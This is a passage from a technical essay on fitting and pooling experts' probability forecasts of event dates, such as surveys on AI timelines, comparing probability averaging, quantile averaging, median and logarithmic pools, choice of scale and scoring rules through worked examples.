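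A sensible compromise is to check every fit against the stated points and accept harmless misses of a few percentage points, such as 51% where the person said 50%. A fit that gives 99.98% where the person said 90% changes their answer. The analyst should also check the misses across all respondents, because small errors mostly in the same direction will shift the pooled curve.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, set a strict standard for fitting curves. They asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI systems will have subjective experience, using both the fixed-year and fixed-probability formats. They had planned to fit gamma curves, but a gamma usually can't match three points. Instead, they tried up to four types of curve for each person, in a set order, and kept the first that came close enough to all of that person's points. Three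 of the types had to come within one year of each point, and the other within one percentage point of probability.

| Order | Type of curve | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metalog | 812 |
| 2 | J-QPD (fixed-probability answers only) | 18 |
| 3 | Mixture of three skewed bell curves | 90 |
| 4 | Shifted lognormal | 194 |
| | None of these | 109 |

The metalog worked for only about two-thirds of respondents. It can fail when a set of answers produces an impossible curve. For example, if someone's 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 10, 12 and 200 years away, the three-term formula above gives dates that get earlier as the probability rises from zero to about 25%.

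The procedure has three drawbacks. The mixture has twelve parameters, far more than three answers can determine, so its shape between and beyond those answers is largely arbitrary. The two tolerances aren't equivalent, because where a curve rises by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, one percentage point corresponds to ten years. Dreksler and colleagues also excluded the 109 people whom no curve fitted (8.9% of the total) from any analysis that needed a full distribution. If those people held unusual views, excluding them could bias the pooled result more than fitting their answers with a slightly inexact gamma distribution would have.

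The best check is to show forecasters the fitted curve. Gosling recommends telling the expert what the fitted distribution implies, for instance the two values that divide it into equal thirds, and asking whether they want to revise anything. ESPAI respondents typed numbers into boxes and never saw a curve. When it is too late to ask, the analyst can at least mark which numbers are fitted. In a review of AI timelines, the research group Epoch AI italicized the values it had filled in from a gamma curve and warned that these would probably misrepresent respondents' beliefs in some important ways.

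### Why the pooled ESPAI curve barely moved

Some of the gamma fits were bad, but Adamczewski found that better curves hardly changed the survey's headline dates. He tried log loss, Weibull and generalized gamma curves, and his own exact interpolation, and none had a dramatic effect on the pooled curve.

He suggests that this is because most of the fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand it, since the errors at several of the stated points looked biased. It is less surprising given that ESPAI pools by averaging probabilities, which divides each person's error by the number of respondents. If 15% of respondents had fits as bad as the one that turned 90% into 99.98%, all in the same direction and at the same year, the average would rise by 15% of 9.98 percentage points, or 1.5 points. The real effect should be smaller, because the errors fall at different dates. One person's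 90% year may be 2050 and another's 2200.

Median pooling can be even less sensitive. If the panel's median for some year is 60%, moving one respondent from 90% to 99.98% doesn't change the median, because that respondent was already above it.

This protection depends on the pooling rule. Under the geometric mean of odds, the same 15% of bad fits would multiply the pooled odds by about 2.6, turning a 50% chance into 72%. The protection also depends on the size of the panel, since with five forecasters, one such fit moves the average probability by two percentage points. It doesn't extend to statements about individual respondents, such as how many give at least a 5% chance of a wait longer than 150 years.

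### How LEAP fits and pools its forecasts

For LEAP's quartile questions, Murphy and colleagues fit a beta curve if the quantity has limits at both ends and a gamma curve if it has a limit at only one. They choose the parameters by least squares on the quantiles, so the error is measured in the question's units. They then combine the curves into a mixture using the survey's weights, which give computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals a quarter of the total each. They estimate the mixture's quantiles by drawing random samples from it.

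They warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails, because the procedure has to extrapolate below the 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile, where half of each forecaster's probability lies. ESPAI's 10% and 90% years leave only a fifth of the probability outside the stated range.

The tails also affect one of LEAP's main findings. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their means. Murphy and colleagues use this to attribute 49% of the total variation to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. But variance depends heavily on the tails, which the forecasters didn't describe. In the AGI example, the gamma curve has a variance of about 460 and the lognormal curve about 930, although they nearly agree at all three quartiles. Using a different family could therefore change the split considerably,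 at least for quantities with no upper limit.

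## Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Once every forecaster has a full curve, the analyst must choose whether to average the curves vertically or horizontally. For Ana and Ben, the choice moved the combined median by seven years. The choice matters more when forecasters disagree by a large factor.

Suppose Carla's median forecast for the wait until an event is 5 years and Dan's is 40. Both forecasts are lognormal, meaning that the natural logarithm of the wait is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Each forecaster therefore puts about two-thirds of their probability within a factor of 2.2 of their median.

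### The two formulas

Let Fᵢ(x) be forecaster i's CDF and Qᵢ(p) the year at which that CDF reaches probability p. The weights wᵢ are zero or more and add up to one. Carla and Dan each have a weight of one half.

Probability averaging: F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x)

Quantile averaging: Q(p) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(p)

Carla's date at level p is 5e^(0.8z) and Dan's is 40e^(0.8z), where z is the standard normal quantile for p (−1.28 at 10%, 0 at 50% and 1.28 at 90%). Their average is 22.5e^(0.8z), which is another lognormal curve. Averaging probabilities gives no such formula for the dates, but any proposed date is easy to check. At 14.1 years, Carla's CDF is 90.3% and Dan's is 9.7%, so their average is 50%.

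| | Carla | Dan | Probability averaging | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% point, years | 1.8 | 14.3 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| 50% point, years | 5.0 | 40.0 | 14.1 | 22.5 |
| 90% point, years | 13.9 | 111.5 | 78.5 | 62.7 |
| Chance within 5 years | 50% | 0.5% | 25% | 3% |
| Chance within 10 years | 81% | 4% | 42% | 16% |
| Chance of more than 100 years | 0.01% | 13% | 6% | 3% |

Probability averaging gives a higher chance than quantile averaging for every deadline up to about 36 years, and a lower chance after that. Its median is also more sensitive to the weights, because neither forecaster puts much probability near 14 years. Giving Carla 60% of the weight moves the median from 14.1 to 10 years with probability averaging, and from 22.5 to 19 years with quantile averaging.

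### Why the means agree and the variances don't

Both rules can be used to draw random dates. The first step is to pick a probability level p at random between 0 and 1 and look up each forecaster's date at that level. Averaging those dates gives a draw from the quantile average. Choosing one forecaster at random, according to the weights, and taking that person's date gives a draw from the mixture.

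For any given p, the second procedure produces on average exactly the date that the first one produces. The two distributions therefore have the same mean, which is 31 years for Carla and Dan. The second procedure also has an extra source of variation, the choice of forecaster, so its variance can't be smaller. The difference is

Var(mixture) − Var(quantile average) = the average over p of Σ wᵢ(Qᵢ(p) − Q(p))².

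Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler established both facts in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). Fakoor, Kim and colleagues note in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) that the inequality also holds for the average fourth, sixth and higher even powers, which depend even more on extreme values.

The mixture's variance has a simple formula. If forecaster i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the average squared date under that forecast is σᵢ² + μᵢ². The mixture's average squared date is the weighted average of these, and subtracting the square of the combined mean μ gives

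Var(mixture) = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The first term is the forecasters' average variance and the second is the variance of their means. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for pooling experts' views in clinical trials, uses an equivalent formula to calculate the pooled spread exactly. Carla's mean is 6.9 years and her standard deviation 6.5, while Dan's are 55.1 and 52.2. Their average variance is 1,381 and the variance of their means is 581. The pooled variance is the sum, 1,962, which gives a standard deviation of 44 years.

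Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows that the variance of the quantile average is smaller than the first of these terms, Σ wᵢσᵢ², unless the forecasters' curves have the same width and shape. The standard deviation of a weighted sum can't exceed the weighted sum of the standard deviations, so the quantile average has a standard deviation of at most Σ wᵢσᵢ. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the variance is at most Σ wᵢσᵢ². For Carla and Dan, the variance of the quantile average is 861, a standard deviation of about 29 years.

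Cooke also points out that the spread of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters' distributions are. If Dan added 50 years to every one of his dates, the mixture's standard deviation would rise from 44 to 62 years. The quantile average would move 25 years later, but its standard deviation would stay at 29 years.

All of this assumes that every forecaster has a finite mean and variance. A forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has neither.

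### What happens to the shape

A *location-scale family* is a set of distributions that differ only by shifting and stretching one standard curve. The normal curves form such a family. If the standard curve has quantiles Q₀(p), each member has quantiles aᵢ + bᵢQ₀(p), where aᵢ is the shift and bᵢ the stretch. Averaging gives

Σ wᵢQᵢ(p) = Σ wᵢaᵢ + (Σ wᵢbᵢ)Q₀(p),

which belongs to the same family. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, give the normal and logistic curves as examples, and note that the combined centre and width are the weighted averages of the individual ones.

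Carla and Dan's quantile average is lognormal for this reason. Their curves both have a log standard deviation of 0.8, and all lognormal curves with that value are stretched versions of one another, although lognormal curves in general are not a location-scale family. If Carla's log standard deviation had been 0.4, the combined curve would not have been lognormal.

Fakoor and colleagues see this as an advantage only if the shape is right. When forecasters use a normal curve as a working assumption, quantile averaging carries that assumption into the result. The same applies to curves that an analyst fitted to three stated points. If the analyst chose a normal curve for everyone, the quantile average will also be normal, but this is not evidence that any forecaster believed in that shape.

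The rules also differ when forecasters agree about the centre but not the width. Suppose two normal forecasts have the same mean and standard deviations of 5 and 15 years. The quantile average is normal with a standard deviation of 10 years. The mixture has a taller peak and heavier tails than the quantile average, with a 2.3% chance of an outcome more than 30 years from the centre, against 0.3%. In their review, Wang and colleagues report Lichtendahl and colleagues' argument that the quantile average may forecast better because of this difference, even where the mixture is already overconfident. The quantile average is narrower still, but it puts more probability at moderate distances from the centre and less far out.

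### What drives each tail

Probability averaging scales each forecaster's tail by their weight, and the other forecaster can't cancel it. Carla supplies nearly all of the 25% chance within 5 years, which is half of her 50%. Dan supplies nearly all of the 6% chance of a wait longer than a century, which is half of his 13%.

Quantile averaging in years gives the later forecaster much more influence over the early tail. At every probability level, Dan's date is eight times Carla's, so eight-ninths of the sum comes from him. The combined date can never be earlier than half of Dan's. Even if Carla became certain that the event would happen today, the quantile average would be Dan's curve with each date halved, and it would give only a 4% chance within 5 years. Probability averaging would give just over 50%. (Averaging the logarithms of the years weakens this effect.)

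The density of a quantile average at level p is the harmonic mean of the forecasters' densities at their own p quantiles, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. Cooke gives the example of 0.01 and 0.99, whose ordinary average is 0.5 but whose harmonic mean is about 0.02. So if one forecaster's density is very low at their p quantile, the combined density at level p is very low too. For late tails, Fakoor and colleagues prove that a mixture of two forecasts keeps the heavier of the two tails, scaled down. The tail of the quantile average thins out faster than the heavier tail, provided that tail is no heavier than exponential.

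For many decisions the early tail matters more. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if the event came within 5 years. It is worth buying if the chance is above 10%. The expected saving is $2.5 million at 25% and $0.3 million at 3%, so the choice between the two rules determines whether to buy it. The gap between 6% and 3% beyond 100 years will change far fewer plans, because people will have decades to revise them, which they won't have if they wrongly dismiss the first five years.

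### Median pooling

With an odd number of forecasters, median pooling gives the same distribution whether we take the median of their probabilities or of their quantiles. To see why, take 2m + 1 forecasters with continuous CDFs. Let M(x) be the median of their probabilities at year x, and let R(p) be the median of their years at probability p.

1. M(x) is at least p exactly when m + 1 or more forecasters give a probability of at least p by year x.
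2. A forecaster gives at least p by year x exactly when their year for p is no later than x.
3. At least m + 1 forecasters have a year for p no later than x exactly when the median year R(p) is no later than x.

So M(x) ≥ p exactly when R(p) ≤ x. R is therefore the quantile function of M, and taking medians vertically or horizontally gives the same curve. Hora and colleagues published the original result in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013), and Taylor and Meng extended it to medians taken along any slanted line between the vertical and the horizontal.

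With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually the average of the middle two values, so it again matters whether probabilities or years are pooled. For two forecasters, the median is the mean. Taking the median of Carla's and Dan's probabilities gives a 25% chance within 5 years, while taking the median of their years gives 3%. Ten forecasters, five like Carla and five like Dan, would produce the same two answers. One remedy is to use one of the two middle values instead of their average. Taking the lower middle probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the later middle year at each probability. In a large panel with many opinions near the centre, the two middle values are close, so these choices make little difference.

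Median pooling resists a few extreme answers, but when a panel is evenly split, one more forecaster can decide the result. If an eleventh forecaster agreed with Carla, the median-pooled curve would become Carla's, with a median of 5 years, whereas agreement with Dan would make the median 40 years.

The mean of the median-pooled curve also doesn't generally equal the average of the forecasters' means. According to Taylor and Meng, Hora and colleagues found that pooling calibrated forecasts by medians still produces a distribution that is too wide, though not as wide as the one produced by averaging probabilities.

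### The logarithmic pool and its veto

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies densities instead of averaging them:

f(x) = c × Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ,

where the constant c makes the total probability one. In a mixture, as *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) puts it, each density keeps its influence, and the result often has several peaks. The logarithmic pool concentrates probability where the forecasts overlap.

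For Carla and Dan, the result is a lognormal curve with a median of 14.1 years and the same log standard deviation of 0.8. It has the same median as the mixture but is far narrower, with 10% and 90% points of 5.1 and 39 years. It gives a 10% chance within 5 years. Its mean is 19 years, while the average of their two means is 31, so this rule doesn't preserve the average mean either.

An analyst can instead take the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds at a single year. At 5 years, this gives a probability of 6%.

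If any forecaster with a positive weight has zero density somewhere, the product there is zero whatever the others believe. This is the rule's *veto*. Ana gave no probability to dates after 2055, where Ben put half of his. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives those dates no probability at all. It has to put the missing probability somewhere else, so it raises the chance of the event by 2030 to about 16%, although both of them said 10%. (This assumes that they spread the probability within each period evenly, or at least in the same way.)

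The veto makes sense if Ana knows of something that rules out dates after 2055, but it is harmful if her zero came from rounding or from a fitted curve that stopped at the last year she was asked about. Fitted curves are least reliable in the tails, so a rule that multiplies tail densities is a risky default for dates.

### If one forecaster is right

The strongest argument for probability averaging is a short piece of probability theory. Suppose one of the forecasters has the right distribution, and the analyst thinks forecaster i is the right one with probability wᵢ. Then

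P(event by x) = Σ P(i is right) × P(event by x, given that i is right) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x).

This is the mixture, the only rule that gives the correct probability at every date. Carla and Dan might disagree because they hold different theories of what causes the event. If the analyst considers the two theories equally likely, the chance of the event within 5 years must be 25%. A figure of 3% would mean that the analyst gave Carla's theory only about a 5% chance of being right.

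The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument for single probabilities. It assumes that one expert's probabilities are calibrated and use all the available information, that the other experts add nothing useful, and that the forecasts give no clue about which expert is the good one.

The last condition often fails, as two comments on the post illustrate. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The average is 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like an excellent buy. The mistake is weighting everyone equally, since nobody who understood lotteries would give the tenth person a 10% chance of being right. But analysts often weight forecasts of dates equally without asking whether they believe the weights, and one careless forecaster in a panel of 20 can add up to five percentage points to the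 chance that the event happens next year.

The other comment describes a simulation in which calibrated experts follow the same stream of news but stop watching at different times. Those who watch longest tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a more extreme forecast is some evidence that the expert knows more. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across many settings of the simulation.

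### If all the forecasts are noisy readings

Quantile averaging suits a different situation, where well-informed people would agree on one distribution and each forecaster reports it with some error. In the simplest version, forecaster i reports that distribution shifted by eᵢ years, so Qᵢ(p) = Q*(p) + eᵢ, where Q* is the shared distribution's quantile function. Averaging gives Q*(p) plus the average error, and independent errors tend to cancel as the panel grows.

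Suppose the shared distribution and the forecasters' errors each have a standard deviation of 10 years. With 100 forecasters, the quantile average has the right width, and its centre is typically off by about 1 year. The mixture's centre is equally accurate, but its standard deviation is about 14 years because it includes the forecasters' errors as if they were uncertainty about the event. Adding forecasters will never reduce that standard deviation.

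Cooke opposes quantile averaging for combining experts but accepts it for interpolation. For example, an expert may have described their uncertainty about how widely a pollutant spreads 10 km and 20 km downwind, when the analyst needs the distribution at 15 km. The two distributions differ because they describe different distances. A mixture of them could be wider than the distribution at 20 km, which would be absurd if uncertainty grows with distance. Quantile averaging avoids this.

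The noise interpretation justifies the narrow quantile average only for a large panel. With few forecasters, their errors won't have cancelled, and the analyst should allow for the error left in the average. If n forecasters make independent errors of similar size, the usual estimate of the variance of that remaining error is V/(n − 1), where V is the variance of the forecasters' means. V is also the term that the mixture adds for disagreement. The analyst should add a tenth of V with 11 forecasters and all of V with two. Adding all of V gives the same variance as the mixture, so the quantile average of two forecasts is too narrow under either interpretation.

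The noise interpretation is also hard to believe for Carla and Dan. Their central 80% ranges, 1.8 to 13.9 years and 14.3 to 111.5 years, don't overlap. If noise alone explained the gap, each forecaster would typically have to be off by a factor of about four, yet each claims a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.2 of the actual waiting time. *bayprior* recommends checking how much experts' beliefs overlap before pooling them, because pooling can hide a real disagreement that the analyst should report separately. The areas under Carla's and Dan's densities overlap by only 19%.

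### If each forecaster knows something different

Forecasters may also disagree because they hold different pieces of evidence, and then neither rule is right. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent parts, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knows the first part and the other knows the second. Each correctly forecasts a normal curve with variance 1, centred on the part they know.

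Both rules centre the combined forecast midway between the centres of the two original forecasts, and the variance of the outcome around that midpoint is 0.5. Both combined forecasts are too wide, since the quantile average has a variance of 1 and the mixture has an average variance of 1.5. An analyst who understood the situation would add the two centres together and know the outcome exactly.

This is a simple case of a general result in Krüger (2024), *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*. If every forecaster's stated uncertainty matches their actual performance on average, the mixture is underconfident by twice the average disagreement. Disagreement counts twice because it makes the mixture both wider and more accurate. Krüger proves that quantile averaging is also underconfident, though its stated uncertainty is no greater than the mixture's, and that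 it doesn't preserve full calibration either.

However, real forecasters are often overconfident. If Carla's and Dan's curves are too narrow, the mixture's extra width may make the result better calibrated. Howerton and colleagues say the mixture can do better in this case, provided that the forecasters' centres also differ somewhat.

### What a wrong choice costs

Both rules find the distribution closest to the forecasters' curves, but quantile averaging minimizes the average squared horizontal distance, while probability averaging minimizes the average squared vertical distance, which is also what the CRPS measures. Krüger shows that the mixture's CRPS therefore beats the forecasters' average CRPS by an amount that doesn't depend on the outcome, which is 5.5 years for Carla and Dan. Taylor and Meng prove that quantile averaging is also never worse than the average forecaster on this score,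 but its advantage varies with the outcome. Either rule can therefore score better on a single outcome. If the event came after 5 years, the mixture would score 8.2 and the quantile average 12.8. If it came after 40 years, they would score 13.7 and 9.8.

Choosing the wrong combined distribution raises the expected CRPS by the same amount whichever one is true, because the increase is the squared vertical gap between the two combined curves, added up over all dates. In this example it is about 1 year. If the mixture is the true distribution, its expected CRPS is 18.8 years and the quantile average's is about 19.9. If the quantile average is the true distribution, its expected CRPS is about 13.3 years and the mixture's is about 14.3.

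A gap that small would be hard to detect in a short record of past forecasts. It also doesn't reflect the difference that matters most to someone with a near deadline, because a CRPS measured in years gives the first five years little weight in a forecast that stretches over a century. The buyer of the $1 million precaution would forgo an expected net gain of $1.5 million by wrongly using the quantile average, and would take an expected net loss of $0.7 million by wrongly using the mixture. With two forecasters this far apart and no record to show which is better, probability averaging is the safer starting point. Quantile averaging becomes more attractive with a large panel whose curves mostly overlap, because errors may cancel, though the two rules also differ less in that case.

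## Choosing the scale: years, logarithms of years or logarithms of compute

An analyst who averages quantiles, unlike one who averages probabilities, also has to choose a scale. Carla's and Dan's median waits of 5 and 40 years average to 22.5 years. Averaging the logarithms of the waits and converting back gives 14.1 years.

### Which rules depend on the scale

A wait of at most 10 years is the same event as a wait whose natural logarithm is at most 2.3. Carla therefore gives both descriptions 81%, Dan gives both 4%, and the average is 42% on either scale. Any rule that combines only the probabilities at each date, such as the geometric mean of odds, also gives the same result on every increasing scale. So does the logarithmic pool if its weights add up to one, because a change of scale multiplies every forecaster's density at a given point by the same factor.

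Median pooling is also unaffected by the choice between years and logarithms of years when the number of forecasters is odd. Taking logarithms keeps the waits in the same order, so the same forecaster stays in the middle. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general result that, under an increasing function, the quantile of the transformed values is the transformed quantile.

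When a panel has an even number of members, the usual median averages the two middle values, so the scale matters again. *Quantiles Equivariance* (2010) illustrates this with two earthquakes of Richter magnitudes 4.21 and 4.70, where magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of shaking amplitude. The midpoint of the magnitudes is 4.45, but averaging the amplitudes gives a magnitude of 4.52. An analyst can avoid the problem by taking the median of the probabilities at each year instead of the median of the years.

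For quantile averaging on a scale h, the general formula is

Q(p) = h⁻¹(Σ wᵢ h(Qᵢ(p))).

If h only changes the unit or the starting point, as in going from years to months, it cancels out. Otherwise it generally changes the result. When h is the logarithm, the formula becomes

Q(p) = Π Qᵢ(p)^wᵢ,

which is the weighted geometric mean of the forecasters' values. (Cooke uses "geometric averaging" for the logarithmic pool, which multiplies densities, not values.)

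Few ways of combining the years at each probability level avoid the choice of scale. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) show in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* that if a rule treats all forecasters alike, never moves earlier when a forecaster moves later, and gives equivalent answers on every increasing scale, it must pick the value at a fixed place in the order, such as the earliest or second earliest. The median of an odd panel is one such rule. But Fakoor and colleagues cite a proof that, among rules applying one formula at every level, only quantile averaging keeps the shape of a location-scale family. An analyst who combines years level by level therefore can't both avoid the choice of scale and keep the family's shape.

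Taylor and Meng also propose averaging along slanted lines, at an angle between the vertical and the horizontal. The result depends even on whether time is measured in years or months, because stretching the horizontal axis changes what a given angle means. They therefore rescale the axis to a length of one, so that angles are comparable across applications.

Even with probability averaging, the choice of scale can matter earlier, when filling in each forecaster's curve between the points they gave. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. A straight line between those points puts the chance within 10 years at 23% if the scale is years and 30% if it is log years.

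### Averaging the logarithms of waiting times

At each probability level, Dan's wait is eight times Carla's, and the geometric mean is √8, or about 2.8, times hers. The combined 10%, 50% and 90% points are 5.1, 14.1 and 39 years. The chance within 5 years is 9.7%, compared with 3% when the analyst averages years. In the earlier example, a precaution was worth buying if that chance was above 10%, so using the log scale puts the chance just below the break-even point.

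These figures match the logarithmic pool's only because Carla's and Dan's curves are equally wide on the log scale. If Carla's log standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 0.8, averaging log waits would still give a median of 14.1 years, but the logarithmic pool would give 7.6 because it gives more weight to the more confident forecaster. Averaging log waits would also still produce a lognormal curve, with a log standard deviation of 0.6, whereas averaging raw years would not.

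The drawback, as with the logarithmic pool, is that the combined mean is 19 years instead of 31 years, the average of the forecasters' means. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) points out that a mean, unlike a quantile, converts directly to a new scale only when the change of scale is linear.

The geometric mean of two unequal waits is always shorter than the ordinary mean, and the percentage difference grows with the ratio between the waits. The ordinary mean would be 6% longer than the geometric mean if Dan's median were twice Carla's, and 59% longer if it were eight times Carla's.

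### Averaging compute

Some forecasts of advanced AI start from the amount of computation, or compute, needed to train it, measured in arithmetic operations. Suppose two forecasters have medians of 10^28 and 10^36 operations. The ordinary average is 5 × 10^35, and it would barely change if the lower forecaster had said 10^20. Averaging the exponents gives 10^32.

These answers differ by a factor of 5,000, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. If the compute that developers can afford grows by half an order of magnitude a year (an assumption for illustration), the gap is about seven years. Real estimates can be further apart. Epoch AI reports a range from 10^24 to 10^52 operations within a single model, biological anchors. At the same growth rate, the ends of that range are 56 years apart.

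With steady growth of this kind, averaging the logarithm of compute is equivalent to averaging years. Suppose developers can afford 10^27 operations today and will reach 10^28 in 2 years and 10^36 in 18 years. The average wait is 10 years, when they reach 10^32, and 32 is the average of 28 and 36. Averaging the logarithms of the waits moves the date again, to 6 years from now.

| What the analyst averages | Combined requirement | Wait |
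|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 × 10^35 | 17.4 years |
| Logarithm of operations, or years | 10^32 | 10 years |
| Logarithm of years | 10^30 | 6 years |

The instruction "average on a log scale" is therefore incomplete until the analyst says which quantity the logarithm applies to. The two entries in the middle row are also no longer equivalent if growth slows or if the forecasters disagree about the growth rate.

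### Where the clock starts

A logarithm turns ratios into distances, so it only makes sense for quantities with a true zero. Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations* explains that one period of time can be double another, but one calendar date cannot, because the zero of a calendar is arbitrary. The logarithm of the year 2041 therefore has no useful meaning, but an analyst can take the logarithm of a 14-year wait after specifying when the wait begins.

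Suppose Carla and Dan gave their forecasts at the start of 2027, so that their medians fall at the start of 2032 and 2067. The table shows the geometric mean of the two waits for different starting dates.

| Clock starts | Carla's wait | Dan's wait | Geometric mean | Combined median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 1 | 36 | 6.0 | 2037 |
| 2027 | 5 | 40 | 14.1 | 2041 |
| 2017 | 15 | 50 | 27.4 | 2044 |
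| 1970 | 62 | 97 | 77.5 | 2047 |
| Year 0 | 2032 | 2067 | 2049.4 | 2049 |

The last row shows what happens when an analyst takes logarithms of calendar years. The result is almost identical to the ordinary average, the middle of 2049, so taking logarithms has almost no effect. The early tail is even more sensitive to the starting year. Moving the start from 2027 back to 2017 cuts the chance that the event happens before 2032 from 10% to 4%.

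*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in case counts. Analysts often add a constant *a* to each count before taking logarithms, to avoid the logarithm of zero, and for very large *a* the transformation is nearly a straight line. The paper's rule of thumb is that the constant makes little difference when the count is more than 5*a*. Starting the clock *a* years early adds *a* to every wait, so by this rule, starting more than one year early is too much for Carla's median of 5 years.

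The date of the forecast is the natural date to measure waits from, since an event that hasn't happened yet can't have an earlier date. But updating the start date in each round of a repeated survey can move the combined median even when no forecaster's answer has changed. If the event has not happened by 2031, and Carla and Dan then repeat their median dates, measuring from 2031 moves the combined median from 2041 to 2037. An analyst comparing survey rounds should check how much of any shift comes from the new start date. The start date also has to come before everyone's early quantiles. Carla's original 10% point was in late 2028, so measuring from 2031 would give it a negative wait, which has no logarithm.

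### Reasons for choosing one scale over another

Measurement theory rules out taking logarithms of dates, but it doesn't decide between averaging waits and averaging log waits, because neither result depends on whether waits are measured in years or months. This reasoning uses scale types introduced by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use these types to guide statistical software ignore long-standing criticisms. The analyst therefore needs reasons from the problem itself to choose between waits and log waits.

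One such reason is the kind of error forecasters make. If they tend to be wrong by a factor, one might triple the right wait while another divides it by three. The geometric mean of those two answers is exactly right, but the ordinary mean is too long. With lognormal errors that have a median of one and a log standard deviation of 0.8, the ordinary mean of a large panel's answers is 38% too long. If forecasters are instead wrong by a number of years, the geometric mean is too short. For example, if the right answer is 22.5 years and two forecasters miss it by 17.5 years in opposite directions, the geometric mean of their answers is 14.1 years.

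Past forecasts can help us choose the scale. Bosse and colleagues regressed the logarithm of a forecast's score on the logarithm of its median, using forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Europe. A slope of 1 would mean that errors grow in proportion to the quantity, which would favour logarithms, and a slope of 0.5 would favour square roots. The slopes were between 0.83 and 0.89. Nobody has a comparable record for AI dates, but the widths of the forecasters' own distributions are weak evidence for logarithms. Dan's median wait and his standard deviation in years are both eight times Carla's, so their stated uncertainty is proportional to the wait.

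The choice of scale also depends on the quantity's limits. A percentage has limits at 0% and 100%, and the logarithm treats them differently. If two forecasts of the share of work that AI assists are 1% and 50%, their geometric mean is 7%. The unassisted shares are 99% and 50%, with a geometric mean of 70%, so the two results don't add up to 100%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 9% and 91%, which add up correctly. Waits have a limit only at zero, and the logarithm exaggerates small differences near it. If a third forecaster changed their 10% point from five weeks to four days, its geometric mean with Dan's 14.3 years would fall from about 14 months to less than 5.

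Knowing how the forecasters reached their answers also helps. Someone who extrapolates compute naturally works in orders of magnitude, while someone who adds up the stages of a project works in years. If Carla and Dan agree on how much work remains and disagree only about the speed of progress, one could average their speeds. This would combine their medians to 8.9 years, earlier than either the ordinary or the geometric mean.

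Finally, some decisions depend on a particular summary of the distribution. A programme that costs $1 million a year until the event happens has an expected cost of $31 million if quantiles are averaged in years and $19 million if they are averaged in log years. If the funder believes each forecaster's mean and gives both equal weight, $31 million is the right budget. For a decision about the next five years, the early tail matters more than the mean, and averaging in log years gives Carla more influence over that tail.

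When the waits differ by a large factor and the analyst has good reason to average quantiles, logarithms of the wait from the forecast date seem the better default. The analyst should still report the result in raw years, because there is usually little evidence for either scale.

### How the scale changes which forecast wins

Scores depend on the scale too. If Carla and Dan's event comes after 20 years, Carla's CRPS is 10.9 years and Dan's is 13.9, so Carla wins. If we convert both forecasts and the outcome to logarithms, Carla's CRPS is 0.96 and Dan's is 0.41, so Dan wins. Carla's median was off by a factor of four and Dan's by a factor of two, but Dan's was further off in years.

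Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring epidemic forecasts on the log scale as well as the usual one. A log-scale error approximates a percentage error, and for exponential growth it equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. Suppose one model overestimates the weekly growth rate by 0.1 for four weeks and another underestimates it by 0.1. The first overshoots by 49% and the second undershoots by 33%, so the first has the larger raw error, but both miss by 0.4 on the log scale.

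They rescored seven models that had forecast weekly cases and deaths in 32 European countries, adding one to every count before taking logarithms. For a single target, the models usually ranked similarly on both scales. When scores were averaged over many targets, the rankings differed considerably between scales, because large countries and epidemic peaks no longer dominated the total on the log scale. One model rose because the log scale penalized its overshooting less. A simple baseline fell because it often put probability on zero, which made its forecasts extremely wide in relative terms. The combined forecast from all the teams came first on both scales, which is encouraging for combining forecasts in general but doesn't show which scale to average them on.

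The analyst has to transform the forecasts and the outcome before calculating the score. Taking the logarithm of a finished CRPS rewards overconfidence. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the correct log standard deviation was 1, forecasters did best by reporting 0.9. Dividing each forecast and outcome by the actual wait can also reward dishonest forecasts.

The logarithmic score avoids the issue, because a change of scale shifts every forecaster's score on a question by the same amount, so the differences between forecasters stay the same. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people who answered the same question using its Peer score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as an average of such differences. Rankings by Peer score would therefore be the same in years and in log years.

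## Handling the probability that the event comes late or never

Carla's and Dan's lognormal curves both rise to 100%, so both forecasters are certain that the event will happen eventually. Many forecasters are less certain, and someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a technology will never exist has a CDF that levels off at 70%.

### Splitting the forecast in two

One can write such a forecast as

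F(x) = p × G(x),

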